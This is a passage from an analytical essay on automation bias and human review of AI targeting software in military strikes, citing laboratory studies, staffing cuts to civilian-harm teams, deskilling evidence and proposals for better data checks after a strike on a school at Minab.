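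*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the researchers had told them the gauges were fully reliable.

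*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports a more recent experiment that comes closer to targeting. Volunteers saw brief images of people marked as enemies or civilians. They had to remember how one of them was marked and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave its opinion, which the researchers had generated at random. When the robot disagreed, the volunteers reversed their decisions in a majority of cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. This happened even though the researchers had first shown them pictures of what drone strikes do to civilians, including children.

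Laboratory studies test volunteers rather than trained officers, and the volunteers' mistakes don't kill anyone. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from an AI or a person. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that training might help, but staff who have had only a short course on a new system may be the most likely to trust it too much.

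Automation bias can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose a headquarters considers 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and careful reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, so 20 wrong strikes go ahead. A new program then halves the errors to 50, but reviewers come to trust it and catch only 30 per cent of them, so 35 wrong strikes go ahead. An army that tested only the program would see fewer errors and miss the increase in wrong strikes.

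Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to if they all use the same records. If three people each had an independent 20 per cent chance of missing an error, all three would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. But an analyst, a lawyer and a commander who all read the same entry listing the site as a "Revolutionary Guard facility" are not making independent checks. For a site like Minab, one person with a new satellite image would have been more useful than several people rereading the file.

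### Time and staff

Reviewers also need time. One of Abraham's sources said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. An officer making this check could spot a woman who had been using a militant's phone, but could not find out that a man on the list was an aid worker or learn anything about the neighbours.

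The thousand targets in Iran average one every 86 seconds, but staff prepared many targets in advance and teams worked in parallel, so this figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. According to the officials, drawing up target lists, which includes judging how each target serves the operation's aims, had taken hours in past conflicts, and Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. Staff could in principle have used the saved hours to order new images of old sites, but the demand for an overwhelming first day compressed the schedule.

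The Pentagon had also cut most of the staff whose job was to look for civilians. After an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, the Biden administration built up teams that map where civilians are, assess who is present and suggest ways to attack that are less dangerous to them. According to people with direct knowledge who spoke to the Los Angeles Times, Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders chose not to involve the team in planning. Reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

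Staffing determines how much attention each group's lives receive, much as a formula does when it assigns weights to those lives. If a careful civilian-harm review takes 30 minutes, reviewing a thousand targets takes 500 hours, which is about one week for ten people working 50 hours each, or ten weeks for one person. Suppose a headquarters had only one person for these reviews but a full staff to prevent its aircraft from hitting its own troops. Even if its software gave everyone equal weight, the organisation would still be partial, because it would find the errors that threaten soldiers and miss the ones that threaten civilians.

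### Loss of moral skill

Officers who spend years reviewing software's recommendations may also become worse at judging without it. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the American philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) argued that soldiers acquire moral skill through practice and may not acquire it if machines take over that practice. An officer who has never had to work out whether a strike is worth the harm it would do will find it hard to recognise a bad recommendation, even with plenty of time. Vallor later allowed that technology could also build such skills, for instance by exposing people to more moral problems than they would otherwise meet.

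Direct evidence from armies is scarce, but medicine is a partial comparison. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. This is another before-and-after comparison, so, as in Somalia, something other than the AI may explain the drop. The study also tested a visual skill, and moral judgement may fade more slowly or not at all.

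An army could test whether its own reviewers catch the software's mistakes. Airport screening software already inserts pictures of fake weapons into scans to check whether screeners are paying attention. A headquarters could likewise insert targets with known faults, such as a clinic with an outdated label, into an exercise and count how many the reviewers reject. It could also make officers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. This would keep them in practice and show how often the software changes their minds, though it would use up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

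### The case for better data

Armies would not necessarily protect civilians better by giving up software. The information that could have saved the school already existed. An analyst had logged the changes, commercial satellites had photographed the playground, and Stewart and Ali found that the school had its own website. A program could compare a thousand files with every available image and public record in a few days, which no person can do, and send the doubtful cases to a human. This check does not require agreement about how much a soldier's life counts against a civilian's, because neither side gains from bombing a school by mistake.

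Earlier American strikes suggest how much harm checks on a target's identity might prevent. For *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (The New York Times, 2021), Azmat Khan examined the military's own assessments of civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria and visited many of the sites. The military attributed only 4 per cent of the cases to mistaken identity. At the sites Khan visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. Better identification could therefore have prevented a large share of the harm there, but not most of it. In the remaining cases, the attackers had the right target but also killed other people. To avoid this, they would have needed to know who was nearby or to attack differently.

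The gap between 4 and 17 per cent is also a warning about training data. If an army rejects a valid claim of civilian harm, its records will list the strike as a success, and a program trained on those records will learn to recommend similar strikes. An army that wants better software therefore has a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to investigate claims like Barakat's properly.

There is still little direct evidence that improved software has saved civilians. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders can't tell how well the functions work without knowing how many anomalies they missed and how many valid targets they flagged. The Pentagon could test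 the functions on old target files, including the Minab file as it stood on 27 February, and publish how many of the known errors they find.
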